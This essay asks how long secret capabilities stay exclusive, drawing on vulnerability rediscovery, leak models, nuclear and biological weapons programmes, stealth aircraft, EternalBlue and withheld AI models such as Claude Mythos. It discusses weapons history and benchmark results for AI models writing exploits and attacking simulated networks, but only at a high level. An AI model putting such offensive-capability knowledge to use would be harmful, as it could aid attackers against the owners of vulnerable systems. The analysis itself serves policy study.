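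The next day, Greg KH added in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that the team behind the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, was getting duplicate bug reports from different groups within the few days it took to merge a fix. Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, complained of "enormous duplication" on the kernel's security list. According to new kernel documentation, also quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often report the same AI-found bug on the same day.

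Torvalds probably went too far when he concluded that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret" (Tom's Hardware). The kernel's documentation now takes the same position and tells people to treat them as public. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI systems could find known AI-discovered vulnerabilities again. It reports that models could rediscover most of them, but that no single run found most of them. Four runs of a model found roughly 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities than one run, and spreading the runs across different models found still more. The test also gave the models the files that contained the flaws, whereas an attacker searching a whole program would first have to work out where to look.

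No known measurement of the collision rate in 2025 or 2026 is comparable with the two studies from 2017. The nearest evidence is on the number of disclosures. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, and that people reported severe bugs at least ten years old several times more often than before. Anyone secretly exploiting one of those old bugs will lose that capability as users install the fix.

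Many of the new reports may concern software that no intelligence agency cares about, so the risk to each secret vulnerability may not have doubled. If it has, the mean life in RAND's data would fall from 6.9 years to about 3.5, and the share surviving five years would fall from 48 to 23 per cent. To find out whether it has, researchers would need another private stock like BUSBY's, with dates from before and after the new models arrived. The duplicate reports that maintainers receive are closer to what Herr and colleagues counted, because they come from people who were trying to get the bugs fixed.

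### Secrets that people keep

Strangers can find a hidden software flaw on their own. Staff can also expose a secret programme they work on. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models this second risk, mainly to show that conspiracies such as a faked moon landing would have come out long ago.

Suppose that *N* people know a secret, and that each has the same small chance, *p*, of exposing it in a given year, whether deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is:

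φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats this as the rate at which exposures occur. If the number of insiders stays constant, the chance that the secret has come out after *t* years is:

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

To estimate *p*, Grimes used three secrets that insiders had exposed. The first was the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed after about six years. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after penicillin became available. The third was the FBI's use of unreliable forensic tests. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 per cent chance of coming out by the time it did. PRISM gave the lowest value of *p*, about 4 in a million per person per year, and the FBI case gave a value 60 times higher. He used the lowest value so that his estimates would favour the conspirators.

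British wartime codebreaking is a useful test because it stayed out of public view from 1945 until 1974. If 10,000 people knew about it (a round assumption), the lowest value of *p* gives a φ of about 0.04 and a 69 per cent chance of exposure within those 29 years, so the secret's survival is only mildly surprising. With 20,000 insiders, the chance of exposure rises to 90 per cent. With the value of *p* from the FBI case, 10,000 people would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of keeping the secret for even five years.

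The original paper also contained a mathematical error. When the number of insiders changed over time, Grimes multiplied the current rate by all the years that had passed. As insiders died, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out could therefore go down, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed this by adding up the risk year by year:

L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt), with the integral running from 0 to *t*

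The correction does not affect the codebreaking estimate above, which assumes a constant 10,000 insiders. If the codebreakers were 25 on average in 1945, about nine in ten would still have been alive in 1974 on the mortality curve Grimes used, and allowing for deaths would lower the chance of exposure by only about one percentage point.

The model's inputs are a bigger problem. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one critic called them "completely unsupportable". The sample has only three cases, and it excludes secrets that insiders kept, which tends to make *p* too high. Grimes also counted far more insiders than probably existed, which makes *p* too low. For PRISM he used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, although most of them would not have known about the programme. Nobody knows whether these errors cancel out.

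The model also assumes that every insider is equally likely to expose the secret. A clerk who handles one part of a codebreaking operation may not know enough to expose it, while a systems administrator may be able to copy all of it. Grimes assumes that any leak is enough to end the secrecy, but the 1967 Polish book that described the work on Enigma had little effect for seven years. The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, which is how the public learned about the Chinese missile silos. It is more useful for showing that a secret becomes harder to keep as more people learn it than for predicting when a particular secret will come out.

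### Digital files

Peter Swire, an American law professor, argues in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015) that secrets have become harder to keep. The half-life is the time it takes for half of a set of secrets to come out, by analogy with radioactive decay. Swire thinks that intelligence agencies can no longer count on keeping a secret for 25 or 50 years. In a preview of the paper, published by Just Security under the same title, he points to the theft from a single agency of personnel records on 22 million American government employees and their relatives.

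With cheap digital storage and the internet, one person can copy and publish an enormous amount of material. According to a summary by Alston Privacy, Swire adds that many information technology workers have libertarian views, which may make them more willing to leak, and that signals intelligence work has changed. He advises agencies to assume that a secret will come out and to plan for when it does.

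In Grimes's terms, these changes would raise *p*. They also let a single leak expose hundreds of secrets at once, so an agency cannot treat the risk to each one as independent. But Swire gives an argument and some examples and does not measure the half-life.

The Shadow Brokers' leak supports both sides. Whoever took the NSA's files got many of its tools at once, much as Swire would expect. But the files also contained the name of fast16, and outside researchers didn't work out what it did until 2026.

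## Once a capability is known to exist, can the method stay secret?

Researchers had a copy of fast16 for years before they understood it. A rival that has only heard of a capability has less to work with, but it knows the capability can be built, which the inventors did not know when they started. Some people think this knowledge is most of the secret, because a competent rival can work out the rest. Others think nearly all the difficulty lies in the rest, and that a capability can stay scarce for decades after everyone has heard of it. Much of the evidence for both views comes from nuclear weapons.

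### Hiroshima as a clue

In August 1945, British officers were holding ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recording their conversations. The most eminent of them, Werner Heisenberg, did not at first believe the news from Hiroshima, and that evening he greatly overestimated how much uranium a bomb would need. About a week later, he gave the others a lecture that explained the physics of the bomb reasonably well. He had learned a few details from the newspapers, but mainly they gave him a reason to redo his calculations.

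Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, explained the basic physics and described several ways of producing the explosive material, including which had worked. A government planning its own programme would otherwise have had to spend money finding this out. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, insisted that the book revealed nothing important, but some of the project's scientists disagreed. The physicist Frank von Hippel explains that the book was meant to show the project's former staff, and journalists, what they could discuss. Its sponsors thought that basic science and general facts about huge factories would come out anyway. The Soviets quickly translated the book into Russian, and their translators noticed differences between editions.

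According to von Hippel, other countries found the book useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves. The Soviets could get many of the details from spies. The sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet intelligence learned of the Western research in September 1941. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that would destroy Nagasaki. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was essentially a copy of that design.

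Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviets one or two years. Soviet physicists also had their own design, which was lighter and more powerful, but they used the American one first because they were more confident it would work. They tested their own in 1951. This suggests that they could have built a bomb without Fuchs, though somewhat later.

The Soviet case is poor evidence about the value of an announcement, because the Soviet government already knew about the American bomb project. After Hiroshima, it gave its own work higher priority. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the attack, Stalin set up a special committee with sweeping powers to build a bomb. So the public use of a capability can speed up a rival's programme even when the rival learns no new physics from it.

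The Americans used a secret capability of their own, codebreaking, to catch Fuchs. According to Williams in *The Fuchs Case*, they deciphered wartime Soviet messages in 1949 and found a report by Fuchs among them. The American and British security services then tried to get him to confess so that they would not have to reveal how they knew.

### A bomb designed from public sources

The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, ran the Nth Country Experiment to find out how far a country could get toward building a bomb without spies. France had become the fourth country with the bomb in 1960, and American analysts were worrying about the fifth, sixth and "Nth". The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, has published the documents the government has released, with most of their technical content removed.

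In the spring of 1964, Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon that would give a small country significant influence abroad if it built a few. They could read anything in the open literature and request unclassified computer calculations, but they had to avoid classified information. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory isolated them from its weapons designers and made them communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because an expert's reaction might have revealed whether an idea was right.

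The laboratory had expected the work to take one year, but it took about three. The physicists chose the more difficult of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because they found it more interesting. Two Livermore scientists who reviewed their work remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. By the end of 1966 the physicists had a design apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to make the device, and in April 1967 they submitted it for a hypothetical test.

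James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer, told Dobson and Selden afterwards that their design "would have made a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. A State Department notice called the design workable. When the two men later briefed officials around the country, Frank told their audiences that the experiment had been a success.

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, suspected that the physicists' bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most. According to the few uncensored sentences of the technical review, Livermore's calculations disagreed with the physicists' own numbers, and the physicists were too confident in their predicted yield. Wellerstein wrote before the release of the briefing papers in which Livermore called the experiment a success. But those papers omit the calculations too, so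 outsiders still cannot check how well the design would have worked.

The physicists said they had two advantages over the much larger and more experienced wartime team. They knew that a bomb could be built, and they could read twenty years of new publications on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics. The experiment cannot show how much each advantage helped, but it suggests that together they helped a great deal, at least for very good physicists. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

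They also produced only a design. To build five to ten bombs a year, a small country would have needed a reactor and processing plants, estimated to cost about $60 million. Running them would have taken several hundred people and about $10 million a year. The design was cheap by comparison, and a country could finish it while still building the reactor.

The National Security Archive noted in 2003 that government censors had removed the list of unclassified publications the physicists used in the experiment. Anyone could read these works, but a rival would save time by knowing which ones were worth reading.

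### The *Progressive* case

Dobson and Selden saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, without testing it. In 1979 the American government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article by the journalist Howard Morland that explained the principle behind the hydrogen bomb. Morland had pieced it together from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that the Atomic Energy Act made such information secret no matter who had produced it. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide.

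The government's case weakened over the following months. A researcher for the defence found detailed weapons reports, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons, then wrote his own account of the principle in a letter to a senator. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

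The government's lawsuit over Morland's article probably helped foreign weapons designers more than the article would have on its own, because it signaled that he was close enough to the truth to worry officials. Without the lawsuit, a designer reading the article would have had to wonder whether Morland had guessed correctly.

The case supports the view that determined outsiders can figure out a secret idea once they know it works. But publishing the idea did not lead to a rapid spread of hydrogen bombs. Five countries had them in 1979. Since then, only India and North Korea have claimed to test one, in 1998 and 2017, and many foreign experts doubted India's claim. Both countries had worked on nuclear technology for decades, so a magazine article is unlikely to have made much difference to either.

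### Skills that documents leave out

MacKenzie and Spinardi think the remaining difficulty lies largely in tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by practice and hard to pass on in documents. Their example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) argues that designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, the skills people learn through practice and can't fully write down. Even the bomb's inventors underestimated this. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had not expected.

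The early copies also took surprisingly long. The Soviets had Fuchs's description, excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken without anything to copy. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the American project, and its design was significantly different. Iraq later bought much of its equipment abroad and still needed time to learn how to run it.

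In interviews, American nuclear weapons designers insisted that even computer programs of up to a million lines could not replace human judgement. The United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers, and that number was shrinking. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the world could in a sense uninvent nuclear weapons. If every designer retired without training a successor, a later generation would have to redo much of the original work. Nick Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the loss of this knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

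The United States has lost such skills itself. In the early 2000s it tried to remake a foam material used in its Trident missile warheads, but many specialists had retired. A review by Alex Spelling in Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), *ISSF Roundtable 9-3*, describes the trouble and rising costs that followed. A foreign government that had stolen the instructions would presumably have found the material at least as hard to make.

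One objection is that some delays attributed to a lack of tacit knowledge may have had other causes. Much of the Soviet effort went into producing plutonium in a country the war had devastated, and better bomb designers could not have sped that up much. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this. They also accept that people who took short cuts might build a crude bomb reasonably quickly, as they say South Africa did to some extent.

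Events since 1995 also show that poorer countries can acquire the skills if they persist. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and North Korea did so in 2006. Libya bought centrifuges and weapon drawings from the Pakistani-led network but had made little progress when it gave up its programme in 2003. A lack of skills seems to have delayed countries with capable scientists and a lasting commitment, and to have hindered Libya much more seriously.

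Nine countries have nuclear weapons more than eighty years after Hiroshima. Judging by that number alone would overstate how hard the weapons are to make, because other countries, such as Germany and Japan, could probably have built them but chose not to.

### Failed biological weapons programmes

Biological weapons are a useful comparison because their materials are much easier to get. If materials were the only obstacle, many more groups should have succeeded. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* argues that a lack of knowledge and organisation stopped them. Her 2014 book of the same name covers the American and Soviet programmes, the smaller ones in Iraq and South Africa, and Aum Shinrikyo's, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

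Living organisms change and respond to small differences in handling, so scientists who work with them rely heavily on experience with a particular organism. Much of this experience belongs to a team rather than to any one person. One controversial influenza study took ten years to prepare and four more to carry out, but its published article was eight pages long. The American and Soviet programmes both had long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites. Aum lost some knowledge when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji.

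A government that hides its method from rivals may also slow down its own researchers. Scientists learn from colleagues, but a covert programme keeps its staff apart and may choose them for loyalty. Iraq began with reasonably good scientists but soon replaced many of them with members of the ruling party.

Her reviewers admired the book but found gaps in the argument. Jacques Hymans pointed out that she never defines success. The Soviets struggled to make a reliable battlefield weapon, but they produced anthrax in enormous quantities, and Hymans thinks the Sverdlovsk leak might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the town. South Africa's programme, which she treats as a failure, carried out its main assigned task of supplying poisons for assassinations. A group that wants to kill many people indiscriminately may need less skill than an army that wants a predictable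 weapon.

Hymans also asked how the Soviet programme achieved anything if it was managed as badly as the book describes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley credits the country's long scientific tradition. Hymans suggested that the programme was so large and fragmented that its scientists could partly escape interference from Moscow, unlike Iraqi scientists under Saddam Hussein. Both explanations are plausible, but five cases are too few to choose between them.

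The barriers may also have fallen since the book came out. Lynn Eden, who introduced the reviews, asked whether the argument would hold for new gene-editing methods, which are faster and easier to use than older ones. In an interview summarised by George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that new tools, including AI, require new expertise of their own. AI systems have improved a great deal since she said this in January 2024, so her answer needs testing again with current ones.

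Public warnings can also prompt a group to start a weapons programme. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that "the enemy drew our attention" to biological weapons by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, wondered whether such American statements were a trick to make terrorists waste their time. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants governments to talk instead about how hard the weapons are to make. The reviewer Alexander Montgomery replied that if they are so hard to make, it might be better to let enemies waste their efforts on them.

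### China and the stealth fighter

Stealth aircraft are a good test of how much a rich, technically advanced country can copy. Anyone could learn the basic theory. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published work on how edges scatter radio waves, and American engineers used a translation of it to design their first stealth aircraft. China had more than the theory. It may have learned from the wreck of the F-117 shot down in 1999, and The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) quotes an account of Chinese hacking in 2007, 2009 and 2011.

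In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), Gilli and Gilli judged that China was still struggling to match American fighters. They compared this with Germany's response to HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship that entered service in 1906 and that Germany matched about three years later. Modern weapons are far more complex, so much more can go wrong when someone copies them. In War on the Rocks, they added that very small imperfections can make an entire aircraft fail or leave it exposed to enemy countermeasures.

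Stolen drawings of a good fighter engine do not supply the factories and experienced workers needed to make one. Gilli and Gilli's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) explains that a failure rate of 0.1 per cent is unacceptable in a fighter with a single engine. Its example of a fighter without good engines is the J-15, an older, non-stealth Chinese aircraft that had to leave behind about half its fuel or half its missiles to take off from an aircraft carrier's short ramp.

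In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), Robert Farley replied that complexity is only part of the explanation. Export controls stop companies and allied governments from selling China the technology, and intellectual property law restricts its access to the industrial tools it would need. He also thought the *Dreadnought* was unusually easy to copy because it combined technologies that already existed. If Farley is right, the American lead depends partly on laws, and China could catch up faster if governments stopped enforcing them.

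China has also gained a lot from foreign technology. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) credits the strategy of absorbing it with most of the Chinese military's current capabilities, while agreeing that advanced technologies are hard to copy. Both claims can be true, because copying may help a country get close to a leader without helping it much to overtake one.

Since 2018 China has narrowed the gap. Its first stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about 34 years after the F-117. China has since built it in large numbers, replaced the Russian engines of the early aircraft with Chinese ones, and introduced a second stealth fighter, the J-35. *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (Military Times, June 2026) reported a US Air Force analyst's view that China still puts too much faith in the technology. In his account, the American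 advantage comes from using stealth as one part of a larger air operation. Air Force officers may favor their own methods, but the point is reasonable, since studying an aircraft reveals little about how its crews train with other units. Thirty-four years is a long delay, although China was much poorer for most of it and may not have tried very hard at first.

### EternalBlue

Someone who steals a working copy of a tool may not need the method behind it. In 2017, criminals and governments used EternalBlue, a program the NSA had kept secret for years, without having to discover the flaw it exploited. The flaw was in the part of Windows that lets computers share files. An attacker could use EternalBlue to take control of a machine over a network without its user opening or clicking anything. The NSA had reportedly used it for about five years, and warned Microsoft after learning that somebody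 had taken it.

On 14 March 2017, Microsoft published a fix for the flaw that EternalBlue exploits. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May, attackers released WannaCry, a worm that used EternalBlue to spread, then encrypted each victim's files and demanded a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days, and British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments.

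The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry. The worm was rather clumsily written. It checked for a web address that nobody had registered, and when a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered it, the worm largely stopped spreading. WannaCry still did enormous damage because its programmers had added a very good exploit that somebody else had made.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as the Russian military, hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no practical way to recover their files. It soon spread beyond Ukraine to international companies, including the shipping firm Maersk, which had to rebuild much of its computer network. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

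Microsoft's fix protected only the machines on which it was installed. The patch gap is the time between the publication of a software fix and its arrival on users' machines. Many organisations were slow to install the fix because they wanted to check that it would not break other software, or because they had lost track of some of their computers. Microsoft had stopped issuing free public fixes for Windows XP, an old version, and released one for it only after WannaCry had begun to spread. However, most victims were running Windows 7, for which the fix had been available for two months.

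NotPetya could also infect computers that had the fix. It collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others on the same network. A company could therefore update nearly all its computers and still lose most of them because it had missed one.

Once a working copy of EternalBlue was public, the NSA lost its exclusive use of the exploit within a day, and secrecy about the method no longer protected anyone. The exploit remained dangerous to other people for months because, although a patch was available before the exploit was published, millions of computer owners each had to install it.

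### When secrecy survives disclosure

The holder of a known capability loses its advantage when a rival develops an equivalent, when a thief obtains a working copy, or when the target deploys a countermeasure. The advantage lasts only until the earliest of these:

T = min(T_develop, T_steal, T_counter)

A holder can therefore lose its advantage to a thief even if its method stays secret. If the method does get out, the holder can still keep its advantage as long as rivals lack something else they need. This has largely happened with the atomic bomb. Three young physicists could apparently work out a design, but that would not have given them the plutonium to build it.

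How long it takes a rival to develop its own version depends on how scarce the materials are and how much tacit knowledge the work requires. It also depends on how many capable rivals are trying. Suppose that each of *n* rivals independently has the same chance, *p*, of succeeding in any given year. The chance that the holder is still alone after *t* years is:

(1 − p)^(nt)

If an announcement raises each rival's yearly chance from 5 to 10 per cent, the results after five years are:

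| Capable rivals | Holder still alone if p = 5% | Holder still alone if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 59% |
| 5 | 28% | 7% |

If the holder has one rival, it will probably still be the only one with the method after five years, even if it announces the capability. With five rivals, another will probably have the method by then whether or not the holder announces, but announcing cuts the holder's chance of remaining the only one by three quarters. Real rivals are not independent, because they hire each other's staff and read each other's papers.

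Secrecy is therefore most likely to remain useful after disclosure if the materials are scarce, the work depends on tacit knowledge, few rivals are capable of it, no cheap countermeasure exists, and a working copy is hard to steal or duplicate. The first three conditions delay independent development, but they do little against theft unless the thief also needs the materials or skills to use what it has stolen.

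| Condition | Nuclear weapon | Stealth aircraft | Zero-day exploit | Trained AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Yes: plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Partly: specialised materials and engines | No: a researcher needs little more than a computer | Partly: large numbers of advanced chips, which several developers have |
| Tacit knowledge | Substantial | Very substantial | Substantial to find the flaw, little to use a finished exploit | Substantial, but staff change employers and researchers publish many methods |
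| Few capable rivals | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: a handful of well-funded developers |
| No cheap countermeasure | Yes | Yes: new radars cost a lot and take years | No, once the software's maker knows | Depends on the use: software makers can repair flaws, but some other harms have no fix |
| Working copy hard to steal or duplicate | Yes | Yes: a wreck is not an aircraft | No | Hard to steal if well guarded, trivial to duplicate |

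Nuclear weapons and stealth aircraft meet most of the conditions, and both remained scarce for decades after the public learned of them. A zero-day exploit meets almost none. Its owner depends on nobody else knowing about the flaw. That can last for years, according to RAND's figures, but the owner has little else to rely on once the flaw becomes known.

An AI model is hard to build, like a bomb, but once finished it can be copied like an exploit. Training a leading model takes expensive equipment and experienced staff, which most of the world lacks but a few other companies already have. The finished weights are files, and a thief could rent the computers needed to run them.

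In 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had put them on the internet for anyone to download. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers avoids this risk, but it still has to let users see the model's answers, and a rival can train its own model to imitate them. The imitation may be worse than the original, but the rival can make it without breaking into anything.

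## How long did AI developers stay alone with the models they withheld?

In February 2019, OpenAI described GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing English, and published samples of its writing. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion weights, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. In what it called a staged release, OpenAI put out a version about a twelfth of that size immediately and larger ones in May and August.

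OpenAI's paper explained GPT-2's design well enough for outsiders to build their own version, and by August the company had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. On 22 August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put a full-size replica online. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. OpenAI released the original on 5 November, almost nine months after announcing it, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have helped prevent misuse, but GPT-2 was probably less dangerous than OpenAI had feared.

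The students' replica ended GPT-2's exclusive period just over six months after the announcement. An exclusive period is the time between when one holder reaches a capability and when it becomes available to others outside that holder's control. In 2026 Anthropic withheld a model far more capable than GPT-2.

### From the leak to the June directive

On 26 March 2026, before Anthropic was ready to announce Claude Mythos, a misconfigured website exposed unpublished material about the model. The leak revealed that the model existed and that Anthropic had it, but not its weights or the method used to build it.

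Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) records that the company withheld it from commercial release and started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access for defensive work. Rivals learned from the announcement that a model could find software flaws and write complete exploits for them without human help, but they still had neither the method nor a working copy.

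That same day, according to press reports, unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. They could reportedly send it requests, but there is no public evidence that they took the weights. Such access is less serious than theft of the weights, which a thief could keep using indefinitely. The developer can end it by closing the account, though the intruder keeps any answers already saved.

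On 9 June Anthropic released two more models, Claude Fable 5 to ordinary customers and Claude Mythos 5 to a restricted group. More people could now use Anthropic's best work, but the weights of both models stayed on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled.

Three days later the American government ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to Fable 5. Anthropic responded by suspending the model for everyone, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. The government later lifted the directive. It had been able to cut off existing users only because none of them had a copy of the model. On 16 June, four days after the directive, the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released the weights of its model GLM-5.2, which no government could have taken back from the people who downloaded them.

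The existence of the Mythos models was the only secret about them that clearly got out. If other developers learned nothing else, they would have had to build an equivalent themselves.

### OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, the same month as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and some people concluded from the two models' similar test scores that Anthropic had never had much of a lead.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains part of the confusion about how GPT-5.5 compared with Mythos Preview. Testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was very close to the first, which came from partway through development, but the second, which Anthropic gave to its Glasswing partners in April, was much stronger. Several of the benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) were also too easy to show a difference between the two models.

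On harder tests, which model did better depended on the skill being tested. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that tests AI models, ran both models on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into an exploit. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. But GPT-5.5 did slightly better, by 70.5 to 65.6, on exercises that require a model to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string.

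In June, OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version of GPT-5.5, more capable and less likely to refuse requests. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it beat Mythos 5 on important benchmarks. In July, a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished ahead of Mythos 5 in a simulated attack on a company network, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

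Counting from the announcement, Anthropic was therefore alone with the capability for between a few weeks and about three months, depending on the test. It must have had the capability for somewhat longer, because the model already existed when the website exposed it in March.

OpenAI also withheld its weights, so a second developer had the capability but the public still did not have a copy. The second developer matters less to the owner of a vulnerable computer than it would to a company that wanted to be the only seller, because both developers can refuse to serve criminals. But each developer adds a set of employees, vendors and servers through which something could leak.

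### Was Mythos exceptional?

Withholding Mythos Preview protected nobody if it could do little that older models could not. Some security experts took roughly this view and said that Mythos was "not uniquely good". Their best evidence concerned finding flaws. The security company AISLE claimed that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used program for transferring data, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the tools his team already had.

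Neither example is conclusive. Recognising a flaw in a known piece of code is easier than searching a whole program for it. Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and other AI tools had already examined it, so there may have been little left to find.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index. It compared each model with the trend in the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

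Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws was harder to judge because no benchmark for it was difficult enough. The organisations using the model reported many more vulnerabilities than before, but they were also spending much more on the search, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It was more confident that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than they did, partly because the new model could check a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it.

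Both camps were therefore partly right. Anthropic's capability was much less exclusive in finding vulnerabilities than in exploiting them. An attacker needs both skills, so the exclusive period for writing exploits matters most.

Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, which assumes developers keep improving at their previous pace. On that trend, another developer should match it by about November 2026, but a competitor working on its own breakthrough could do so sooner.

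### Measuring how far open-weight models lag

For the public, the exclusive period ends when somebody releases an equally capable model that anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, and in July 2026 it published its first estimate of how far open-weight models were behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open-weight model with a closed one (a model whose weights its developer keeps) that performs about equally well. The lag is the time between their releases:

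lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the closed model it matches

AISI used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. A technically minded beginner could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 normally require a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, performed about as well as two closed models from February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, matched a closed model released five months before it.

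The second test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines, and a full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was not among the best even when it was released.

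AISI estimated from the two tests that the lag was 4 to 7 months. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treated the network result as weaker evidence because it had far fewer networks than short tasks. The simulated network also had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. One long run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker can sometimes make up for a less reliable model by trying more often, so a comparison that gives each model the same number of attempts may understate how useful the cheap ones are.

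All the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before Mythos Preview. AISI's result showed that by June, open-weight developers had reached the level closed models had reached in February. It could not show how soon they would reach April's level, and AISI warned against using it to predict whether open-weight developers would repeat the jumps in capability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

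CAISI reached a similar result with different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model's hacking ability at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, four months older. To compare models that had taken different tests, CAISI placed them all on one scale, where 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In the simplest version of such a scale, a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *b* with probability:

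P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((b − θ)/400))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is 400 points higher, its odds of success are ten to one, or about 91 per cent.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and tested the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off. The scores therefore compare what the models can do. Ordinary customers of the American companies would have got less help with the safeguards on. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent, well under half of Mythos Preview's score.

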